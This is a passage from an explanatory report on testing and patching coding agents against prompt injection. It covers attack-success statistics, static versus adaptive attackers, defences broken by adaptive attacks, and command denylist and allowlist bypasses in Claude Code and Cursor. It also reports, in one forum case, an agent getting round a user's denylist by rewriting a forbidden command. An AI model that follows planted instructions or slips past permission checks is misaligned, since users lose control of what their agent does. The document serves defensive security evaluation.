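Five successes are too few to estimate p precisely. A standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.16%, so the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.4%. Even this range is too narrow if the runs were not independent, and they probably weren't, because Gray Swan ran each of the 1,804 attacks about four times on average, for a total of 7,124 runs.

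The formula fits the other Claude models less well. From Opus 5's rate of 0.4% for one attempt, it predicts 5.8% after 15 attempts, but the published figure is 4.8%. For Fable 5, it predicts 8.6%, but the published figure is 6.5%. Rounding can't account for gaps of this size. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of attempts in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. Its average rate for one attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts 14% after 15 attempts. But the weak scenario reaches 79% and the others stay at zero, so the actual average is 7.9%.

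In that example, an attacker who finds the weak scenario has a 79% chance of success, even though the average grows more slowly than the formula predicts. A developer should therefore ask for each scenario's results separately, especially for scenarios that resemble their own use of the agent.

(The averages may also be more complicated than they look. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that 1.13% of the runs passed to an older model failed, and 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 answered itself. Both are about twice the 0.6% in the table. One possible explanation is that the table gives every scenario equal weight, whereas the other two figures count every run equally.)

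Whether attacks succeed independently also matters in real use. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. A thousand separately chosen attacks, each with a 0.07% chance of success, would have about an even chance of at least one success. A thousand copies of one email all share the same wording, so if the model responds to it consistently, the attacker compromises either every agent that reads the email or none of them. The expected number of victims could be the same in both cases, but the actual number for the copied email depends almost entirely on how it is worded.

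### When no attack succeeds

Even if an agent resists every attack in a test, the true success rate of those attacks could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound on that rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no successes, the upper bound is 1%, and at that rate an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

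Willison quotes the result of a test of Claude Code's automatic mode, in which testers tried 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic commissioned the test from a third party, which ran each scenario ten times (Crosley, 2026, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

By the rule of three, 720 clean trials put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.42%. This assumes the trials are independent, but ten runs of one scenario are not. If an agent that resists a scenario once would nearly always resist it again, the test is closer to 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4%. The appropriate bound is probably between these figures. Reports of a clean result should give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of runs, because a large number of runs may cover only a few attacks.

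Even the 0.42% bound applies only to the average success rate of attacks chosen the way the testers chose theirs. Let q be the share of the test's attacks that belong to a certain kind, and s the success rate of that kind. The kind contributes q × s to the average, so s can be no higher than the average divided by q. If the kind makes up half the test, an average of 0.42% limits its success rate to 0.84%. If it makes up one attack in a thousand, it could succeed every time without pushing the average above 0.42%. If the test doesn't include it, the average puts no limit on its success rate.

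An attacker can choose a kind of attack with a small q. In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in automatic mode that, according to Crosley, worked in three of five runs. A success rate of about 60% for one attack is consistent with a bound of 0.42% on the average for others. More runs of the original 72 scenarios would probably never have revealed the problem.

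A team can use the inventory of what the agent reads to count how many of the test's attacks arrived by each route. If none arrived through error reports, for example, the test did not measure the agent's resistance to attacks by that route, however good the overall score.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many of the butterflies in a forest belong to species they haven't caught yet. The usual method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample contains n observations, and f₁ kinds have turned up exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

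f₁ / n.

Suppose testers collect 100 successful attacks on an agent and sort them by strategy. Sixty use strategy A, 25 use B, 10 use C, and the remaining five each use a strategy that appears only once. Then f₁ is 5, and the estimate is 5/100, or 5%. This is sensible because, if each attack were removed in turn, its strategy would be missing from the other 99 in five of the 100 cases. Those five attacks would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest.

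The estimate is of how often new strategies will turn up, not how many there are, so the missing 5% could be a single strategy or hundreds of very rare ones.

Software testers have used this idea for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Even if a fuzzing campaign finds no failures, the next input could have caused one. Marcel Böhme's 2018 paper *STADS* proposed treating fuzzing as a search for undiscovered species, where a species might be a part of the program's code that an input can reach. If hardly any recent inputs have reached new code, the next one probably won't either, so it probably won't expose a new kind of failure.

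This works well when the fuzzer draws every input in the same way. Many modern fuzzers instead keep the inputs that reached new code and alter them to generate later ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the ordinary estimators substantially underestimated the remaining risk for these fuzzers, so an engineer who relied on them would stop testing far too early. They were able to develop corrected estimators because they knew how the fuzzer adapts.

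Nobody has such a description of human attackers, whose choices are even further from random sampling. In the example, if the developer blocked all eight known strategies and attackers went on choosing as before, only about 5% of the formerly successful attacks would still get through. But the patch itself changes which attacks people try. Attackers who notice that the known strategies have stopped working will look for others, and from then on every successful attack will be of a kind that the sample missed.

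Competition data also violate the assumption because participants reuse attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 almost identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When someone submits a new strategy twice, it no longer counts as a kind seen once, so f₁ falls and the collection looks more complete, although the second submission adds nothing new. Counting each strategy once per participant would remove some of this effect.

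A Good–Turing estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to condense nearly 1,000 clusters of attack descriptions into 27 strategies, then assigned every attempt to strategies on that list. This is reasonable for comparing strategies, but no attack can count as new when the list is fixed, so the estimate would be at or near zero. It could be much higher with the original clusters. The estimate is best used as a warning, because a high value shows that even the current testers are still finding new kinds of attack, while a low value may only mean that they keep trying the same kinds.

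Another result from the competition suggests that many attacks remain undiscovered. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended, with no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks. This is only weak evidence about new strategies, because many of the successes repeated earlier ones.

### Models that attackers have targeted, and models that have seen the answers

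A collection of known attacks is harder on the models that people attacked to build it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran all 2,679 attacks from the first benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them, or about 67. Participants in the competition had found 44 of the attacks by working on Opus 4.5, and at least half of these worked on it again. These 44 attacks made up under 2% of the collection but caused about a third or more of the model's failures. An equally robust model that was not in the competition would have scored noticeably better.

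For this reason, Anthropic's September results leave out models that the competitions had targeted. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but it also means that each was tested with attacks developed on other models, which are easier to resist than attacks developed on the model itself.

Training can bias the result in the opposite direction. Gray Swan gives each participating laboratory the attacks that succeeded against its models, so that it can improve those models. A laboratory that trains its next model on those attacks may teach it to resist prompt injection in general, or only to recognise those texts and similar ones. Ye and colleagues described this ambiguity, and the score alone won't show which of the two the model has learned.

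Keeping some attacks secret reduces this problem. Gray Swan publishes the software for its first benchmark but withholds most of the attack texts, and the testers of Claude Code's automatic mode kept their scenarios from Anthropic. However, outsiders can't examine secret attacks, and a model may still have learned about the same strategies from other examples.

### What static tests are good for

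Anthropic warns in its system card that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security". It also reports there that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1 when the model ran without its injection probes. Developers still have good reasons to keep running static tests.

Tests against known attacks are cheap to run, and a developer can repeat them under the same conditions after changing one thing. Reflection AI ran such a test with and without a short policy in its harness that tells the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. With the policy, the attack success rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam and from 32.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Because everything else stayed the same, the policy is the obvious explanation for the improvement. An adaptive attacker would have changed its attacks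 between the two runs, making the policy's effect harder to isolate.

Repeating the test can also reveal that a defence has made the agent less useful. Beam completed one percentage point fewer of its ordinary tasks with the policy than without it, a difference of about one task in 97. Dhouib and colleagues found a more serious problem with some earlier methods of training models against injection. One trained model had permission to change a password but stopped to ask the user for the verification code. It could have retrieved the code with its tools, as the original model did. It had apparently learned to distrust any guidance in a tool output, including guidance it needed for the task.

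Static tests also protect against attackers who copy published attacks, which takes little skill. The group of 63 similar entries shows how much attackers can reuse one template with only small changes. If an agent fails against a published attack, its developer knows there is a problem without any theory of unknown attacks. A bad result is therefore much easier to interpret than a good one. If one fixed template succeeds in 43.4% of episodes, an attacker who can choose among templates will do at least as well in the same episodes.

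The same tests can catch regressions, which are old weaknesses that return when a developer updates the model, the harness or a prompt. Old attacks are suitable for this, but the number of runs matters a great deal. Attacks don't work every time, even on the model they were written for, so a single failed attack after an update proves little. If attacks succeed 0.07% of the time, a test with 1,000 independent runs has about an even chance of finding no successes. If an update doubled that rate, the same test would still find none about a quarter of the time. A developer would need many thousands of runs to notice a change that small, but ten runs of a blocked attack would almost always be enough to notice that it had started working half the time.

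## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

An agent's worst result in a static test, which uses a list of known attacks, shows only the minimum extent of its vulnerability. An adaptive attacker, which may be a person or a program, can reveal more by revising its attacks after seeing how the defence responds and finding wordings that aren't on the list. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, retested an agent this way. Its new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for known attacks.

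The 81% figure comes from testing one agent against one group of attackers. Attackers with less time or more information would have produced a different figure. To interpret an adaptive test, a reader needs to know what the attackers knew, what they saw after each attempt, and how long they could keep trying.

### The attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with partial access can send the model any text and see the probabilities it assigns to possible replies. An attacker with the least access sees only the replies. Someone who attacks a commercial coding agent usually has the least access. Someone who plants text in a stranger's repository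 may not see the replies at all, because they go to the agent's user.

Knowing how the defence works gives attackers a separate advantage. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of planted text. An attack program given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given the published design and code succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

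Giving an attacker more information can make it weaker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack program against PIGuard, a detector that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. The program normally received only the success rate of each text it wrote, and its best texts succeeded 28.0% of the time. When the researchers also gave it PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%. They think the program focused on getting past the detector and wrote texts that were worse at steering the agent. A tester who wants a hard test should therefore try several levels of feedback and report the highest success rate.

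Ma and colleagues normally gave their attacking program little feedback because real attackers often get little. A thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive but can't see how many agents ignored the planted text. The program also wasn't told which defence was in place or what the user had asked for, so a single text had to work for several different requests. It had six rounds to improve that text. More rounds raised its average success rate against PIGuard only slightly, from 26.0% with two rounds to 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. In the banking and team-chat tasks, the program had stopped improving by the sixth round, but in the travel-booking tasks it made most of its progress after that.

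Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence works, however much computing it takes to break. Breaking good encryption would take more computing power than any existing technology can supply. In their view, a defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in a day doesn't offer that kind of security. A developer who is estimating residual risk has more reason to care how much computing power an attack takes, because fewer people will mount an attack that needs a lot of it. But once somebody has found a wording that works, others can copy it with almost no effort.

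Testers need to count an attacker's practice attempts separately from attempts on the real target. An attacker may fail thousands of times on a private copy of an agent and then plant one text where the victim's agent will read it. The victim has one chance to notice the attack, however long the attacker practised. Published tests often report only one of these two counts.

### Defences that had passed static tests

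Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used three kinds of program and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The programs all worked in roughly the same way, proposing texts, scoring the results, and using the best ones to write the next batch. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

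Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, had looked especially good in static tests. Spotlighting marks outside text, and Microsoft used it in parts of its Azure DevOps server. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate also rose from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

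These results show that each defence can be broken, but they can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. Some of the 12 were also designed to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so their failure is only indirect evidence about planted text. None of the tests involved a current coding agent with all its protections switched on.

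Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously hostile. The same problem would arise with coding agents, since a detector strict enough to catch such texts would also flag a lot of ordinary text that the agent needs. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with their more limited attacker and ten defences. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, the attacker's success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% in the static test to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The rate was much lower against Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, at 7.7%.

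In the AgentDojo tasks, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by at most seven percentage points. But in a second benchmark that Ma and colleagues ran, with tasks on GitHub, shopping and daily life, agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of their ordinary tasks. Agents that complete so little are likely to fail at an attacker's tasks too, so a low attack success rate on that benchmark would be weak evidence that Progent blocks attacks.

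Both studies tested PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues broke it 71% of the time with a program that could see PIGuard's confidence scores. Ma and colleagues used less information and succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences come partly from the attackers and partly from the underlying models, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects. All four rates are higher than the 0% that Ma and colleagues measured for static attacks against PIGuard on every AgentDojo model they tested.

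In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested both static and adaptive attacks, using two small open models. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. The adaptive attack's success rate was higher by an average of 20.1 percentage points on one model and 11.5 on the other. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some defences that static attacks rarely beat.

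Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. To save money, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, but measured the static rates on all 420. Even a static attack would probably have succeeded more often on those 40 than on the full set.

He and colleagues also trained a defence called RETA, which teaches a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attack programs each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, and the averages for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. This is better evidence than a static score, because the programs could adapt to the defence. But the result comes from the defence's own designers, and the programs they used may be weaker than human attackers. In one part of the study by Nasr and colleagues, a search program succeeded in 69% of the cases, while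 the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The humans had the advantage of numbers, but they found real weaknesses that the program missed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to the material the agent reads. Some specify the action and every detail, others specify the action but leave details such as the amount of a payment to a document, and the vaguest tell the agent to do whatever a document says. On the GitHub tasks, attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time when the request was fully specified, whichever defence was used. When the request left the action open, the rate reached 77.8%. Developers often give coding agents open requests, such as to investigate an error and fix it, so a team that tests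 only precise requests could badly underestimate its risk.

### Two attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios

The most informative results on adaptive attacks against coding agents are in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, because they show what happens when only the attacker improves. Gray Swan, which runs the attack competitions, has an automated attacker called Shade that combines search, reinforcement learning (learning from its successes and failures) and ideas from people. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

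Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The test used the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models used "thinking", meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Injection probes inspect material before the model acts on it and flag likely injections.

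| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 | 2.05%; 18 | 56.87%; 38 | 12.80%; 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%; 31 | 2.42%; 20 | 86.87%; 40 | 34.09%; 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 | 0.39%; 11 | 90.93%; 40 | 18.21%; 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 | 0.09%; 5 | 19.47%; 36 | 15.76%; 35 |

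Without probes, Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and Sonnet 5's rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. A developer who had seen only the first attacker's results might reasonably have called Sonnet 5 almost immune. No single multiplier would have corrected those results, because the rates rose by very different factors: about 65 for Sonnet 5, 34 for Opus 5, nine for Fable 5 and six for Fable 5.1.

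The order of the models changed too. Opus 5 did much better than Fable 5 against the first attacker and slightly worse against the stronger one. For Sonnet 5, the safer thinking setting also changed. The first attacker succeeded less often with thinking off (0.15% of attempts, compared with 0.3% with it on), but the stronger attacker succeeded about twice as often with thinking off (40.30%, compared with 19.47%). The first difference was weak evidence because it amounts to roughly 12 successes compared with 24, each in 8,000 attempts, but a team that relied on it would have chosen the setting more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

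Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 against the stronger attacker, partly because of how often a filter handed its requests to an older model. All of the successful attacks occurred when that older model handled the request. Adding the probes reduced Fable 5.1's attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest of any model with probes, but the number of scenarios the attacker could break fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would help a good deal against an attacker who gets one try, but would mostly just delay one who gets 200.

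The probes also helped some models far more than others, stopping about 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. If they had stopped the same share for both models, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 with probes would have been about 4% instead of 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks that can fool Sonnet 5 also tend to be hard for the probes to detect. Whatever the reason, a developer needs to test the model and the detector together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can give the wrong combined rate.

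These results reverse the ranking from the static test in the same Anthropic system card. In the static test, Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a graphical interface, and attackers almost never succeeded in coding tasks. Shade's version for graphical interfaces succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, while both coding versions succeeded far more often. The coding and interface attackers are different programs, so the adaptive figures don't prove that coding is the more dangerous use, but they are reason enough for a team not to decide where to put its defences from the static figures alone.

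Comparable figures for other developers are scarce. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI's system card lacked measurements of how its defences hold up under sustained attack. The Anthropic figures are also a release behind. The system card for Fable 5.2 came out in November, and the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, indicate that it has a section on prompt injection in agents. The newer card is the better starting point for a team using that model.

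### Why the average rate misleads

Sonnet 5's rate of 0.3% against the first attacker looks low enough to ignore, but 200 attempts give even a rare event many chances to happen. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be

1 − (1 − 0.003)²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

The attacker's roughly 24 successes all occurred in seven of the 40 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, the attacker would have broken about 18 scenarios.

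For Opus 5, the same calculation with a rate of 2.68% predicts that the attacker would break practically all 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 27. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Here too, the result is lower than the calculation predicts. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99%.

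The successful attacks on Sonnet 5 were clustered in seven scenarios. Most scenarios withstood 200 attempts, a better result than the average success rate would suggest. In the seven that failed, about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, nearly six times the average. A team whose work resembles one of those seven should plan for the higher rate.

A scenario in which one attacker never succeeds can still be vulnerable to a stronger one. By the rule of three, 200 failures in a row put the upper bound on an attacker's success rate at about 1.5%, assuming independent attempts. Against Opus 5, the first attacker failed 200 times in each of 13 scenarios, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts across all 40 scenarios. Even if the stronger attacker succeeded every time in the other 27, it must have averaged about 72% in those 13, far above the 1.5% bound.

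The bound covers only texts like the first attacker's, and the stronger attacker wrote different ones. More attempts by the first attacker would have tightened the bound, but it still would not have applied to the stronger attacker. A developer with money for more testing may therefore gain more from trying a different attacker than from running the old one for longer.

The number of broken scenarios also depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. A report should therefore include results for fewer attempts too, since a scenario that fails on the second attempt is much more worrying than one that fails on the 199th.

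### How realistic the attacker is

Anthropic calls the assumptions behind the Shade tests deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios it is later tested on, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. It regards the stronger attacker's results as a stress test, not a forecast of what users will experience, but it plans to use that attacker as its main coding benchmark.

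Nasr and colleagues follow the opposite convention, common in computer security, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of resources. A good result against a weaker attacker may reflect the attacker's limitations rather than the strength of the defence. The two positions differ partly because Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence can be relied upon, while Anthropic's objection concerns how often its users will be harmed.

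The objection that real attackers would know too little is only partly convincing for coding agents. An attacker who targets an open-source project can read the whole repository and run the same commercial agent on a copy of it. The attacker would still not know the user's request, permission settings or connected services. These gaps matter, but an attack can work despite some of them. The attacker in *AutoDojo* knew neither the request nor the defence and still got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases on the weakest model. An attacker can also replicate a vendor's default settings more easily than an unusual setup.

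Attempts on a live target are easier to detect than practice, because the victim can't see what happens on the attacker's own machine, although the company that supplies the model might notice a suspicious account. Two hundred attempts on one team might attract attention, but an attacker could instead make one attempt on each of 200 teams, which would give each team very little to notice. If the stronger attacker's success rate of 12.80% against Fable 5.1 with probes carried over to such a campaign, about 26 of the 200 attempts would succeed. The real rate would probably be lower, because the attacker could not have practised on each team's exact situation.

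An attack can also fail without the user noticing, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction may finish its task normally. If a probe flags the text, there is a record of the attempt, but it helps only if a person or program acts on it before the attacker finds something that works. A team that wants to rely on Anthropic's argument should therefore check whether it would notice ten failed attempts, or even two hundred.

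In other respects the Shade tests are easier on the model than a determined attacker would be. Shade learns from earlier Claude models and doesn't revise its methods while attacking the newer ones. An attacker who could practise on the current model, with its probes running, might do better. Nasr and colleagues' program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors when it received the detectors' scores. Such an attacker could improve only slightly on the 90.93% for Opus 5, but much more on the 19.47% for Sonnet 5.

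Gray Swan could settle part of the disagreement by training the attacker, Shade, on 30 of the 40 scenarios and testing it on the other ten. If the success rate fell sharply on those ten, Anthropic would be right that advance knowledge explains much of Shade's success. If it barely fell, Shade would have learned methods that carry over to new situations, and the high rates would be much more relevant to ordinary users. The published tables can't show which is true, because Shade practised on all 40 scenarios.

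### Routes that the test leaves out

An adaptive attacker can vary only what the test lets it vary. *AutoDojo* sets in advance a place in an existing document and an action that the attacker must trigger. The attacker can rewrite its own text as often as the budget permits, but it cannot change the rest of the document. Shade is likewise limited to its 40 scenarios. Of the three parts of an attack (route, wording and action), these programs explore the wording thoroughly but keep the other two fixed.

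An adaptive attacker that could only inject text into code comments and pull request descriptions would never have found the route through Sentry's error reports, however many new wordings it tried.

More scenarios can reduce this limit, but more computing power does not remove it. A team can add at least one scenario for each route in its inventory that the test leaves out, starting with the routes that strangers can write to. It should also vary the harmful action, since an agent that refuses to send a password to a stranger may still agree to change a build setting. The team should record any route without a scenario as untested, rather than give it the average score of the tested routes.

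Human testers can look for attack routes missing from a test if the rules let them. A tester who may edit only the text in a marked field is confined to that route, just as a program is. A tester who receives a working copy of the agent, with its usual tools and connections, can investigate what else the agent reads and who can write to those sources. Security researchers examined particular products in this way to produce the Sentry and Azure DevOps demonstrations. Such work is slow, hard to repeat, and doesn't produce a clear success rate. A team that has money for only one kind of adaptive test has to choose between measuring attacks through known routes and looking for new routes.

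## Checking what a patch closes and what it leaves open

When testers or outside researchers find a working attack, the developer usually releases a patch and calls the problem fixed. "Fixed" may mean that the agent now ignores one particular sentence, or that no sentence can make it do a certain thing, and the remaining risk is very different in each case. A team can tell which is true by comparing what the patch changed in the product with the three parts of the attack: route, wording and action.

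### Five kinds of patch

| Patch | What it closes | What it leaves open | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known wording | Certain wordings, on the routes the filter inspects | Other wordings, and the same wording by other routes | Reword the attack, and send the original by a second route |
| Further model training | Nothing completely, but many wordings work less often on every route | Wordings unlike those in the training | Use attacks the developer didn't train on, and measure ordinary tasks too |
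| New permission prompt | An action, if the user refuses it | The route, the wording, and any way to the action that skips the prompt | Look for other ways to the action, and find out what an approval covers |
| Repaired software flaw | One way to an action, whatever the wording | Other flaws that permit the same action | Confirm the installed version and test the repaired code directly |
| Removed feature | Whatever depended on the feature | Old installations, and the feature's replacement | Find machines with the old version, and test the replacement |

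Sentry's filter against planted error reports checks their wording. Microsoft's patch for Copilot's automatic approval setting works like a new permission prompt, so planted text can still influence Copilot in other ways.

Further training is the hardest kind of patch to assess, because old attacks can still work on several later models. Anthropic tested browser agents by running attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 on later models without injection probes. The attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Sonnet 5, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 6.04% against Fable 5. Anthropic gives no rate for Opus 4.7, so these figures don't show how much the later training helped, but some of the attacks still worked.

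A repaired flaw in the harness is easier to check than a trained model, because ordinary software usually behaves the same way every time. A developer can send the harness a command it should now refuse, with no model involved, and see in one run whether it does. Testing a trained model takes hundreds of runs and gives only an estimate of how often the attack works.

### Two lists of forbidden commands

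A harness needs a rule for which commands to run without asking the user. With a blocklist, also called a denylist, it asks about the commands on the list and runs everything else. With an allowlist, it runs the commands on the list and asks about everything else. A dangerous command missing from a blocklist therefore runs without the user's approval, while a harmless command missing from an allowlist only leads to an unnecessary question.

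In 2025 Claude Code used a mixture of the two. It allowed a few commands to run without approval because they normally only read data. Some of these commands have options that do more than read, so Anthropic added a blocklist of patterns for the harness to reject. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways past this check, each of which let the agent run an attacker's commands without approval. Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist in version 1.0.93 rather than adding more patterns.

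Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. According to the advisory, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the agent's context to exploit the flaw reliably. The patch did not address that content, so planted text could still lead the model to attempt a dangerous command, but the harness was now more likely to stop and ask for approval.

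Allowlists can also contain mistakes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) records an earlier flaw in which Claude Code's default list of safe commands was too broad, so the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. That flaw affected versions before 1.0.24, and the later one affected every version before 1.0.93, so a user who had updated only to 1.0.24 was still exposed to the later flaw. A third advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), describes another way past the read-only check, which let the agent write files anywhere on the machine. It dates from November 2025, but advisories can appear months after a fix, so the date alone doesn't show whether this flaw survived the redesign.

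Cursor instead let users write their own denylist. In auto-run mode, the agent ran any command that wasn't on the list. In July 2025, *The Denylist Delusion* (Naamneh and Gold, 2025) reported four ways around the list and argued that every command a user could forbid had infinitely many substitutes with the same effect. Cursor first replied that users should have written more careful lists. If that argument was right, no amount of care would have been enough. Cursor eventually told Naamneh and Gold that it was "officially deprecating the denylist feature in release 1.3".

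The denylist could fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent had started a server with a program on the user's denylist. The agent was doing ordinary work and apparently found another way to write the command, so a filter for hostile text would have had nothing to detect.

Naamneh and Gold, whose employer sells a security extension for such editors, recommended the allowlist until the denylist was gone. It was a better design, but researchers soon found ways around it too:

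- NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a bypass in versions below 1.3. It affected only users who had changed the default setting, which asked for approval of every terminal command.
- HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another, in versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.
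- danusminimus, in *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, gives the history of a further flaw. Cursor received the report in August 2025, called the issue systemic in September and released a fix in January 2026.

Both companies had made a real improvement by moving unforeseen commands from "run" to "ask". But an allowlist still relies on the harness to predict what a command will do from its text, and the program that executes the command may interpret that text differently. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a record of changes to the company's documentation, Cursor clarified in June 2026 that its allowlist and the classifier that reviews commands are best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

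Removing a feature can also push users towards a less safe setting. In *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, a user couldn't find the allowlist after Cursor 2.0 came out and threatened to cancel their subscription. This user rejected one of the remaining options, which was to let the agent run everything. A less cautious user might have accepted it, so a team should check which setting people choose after a feature disappears.

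### Plugin4Shell

Plugins are add-ons that can give a coding agent new instructions, tools and code. Agents download them from catalogues called marketplaces. A plugin's owner could get a harmless version through review and then change it, so marketplaces introduced pinning. With pinning, the catalogue entry specifies one snapshot of the code by a 40-character identifier, and the agent should install only that snapshot.

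*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but didn't verify what they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code without the user clicking anything, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. A team's inventory would then have listed the plugin as reviewed even if a stranger had written its code the day before.

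The repair takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The line compares the installed snapshot with the pinned one and stops if they differ. The agent has to make this comparison because it turns the pin into files on the user's machine. AIR notes that marketplaces could reduce the risk by accepting fewer hosting sites, but they would have to exclude some that the agents officially support, and Gemini CLI would remain vulnerable.

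AIR notified the four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Google said it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no fix for Copilot as of 27 September.

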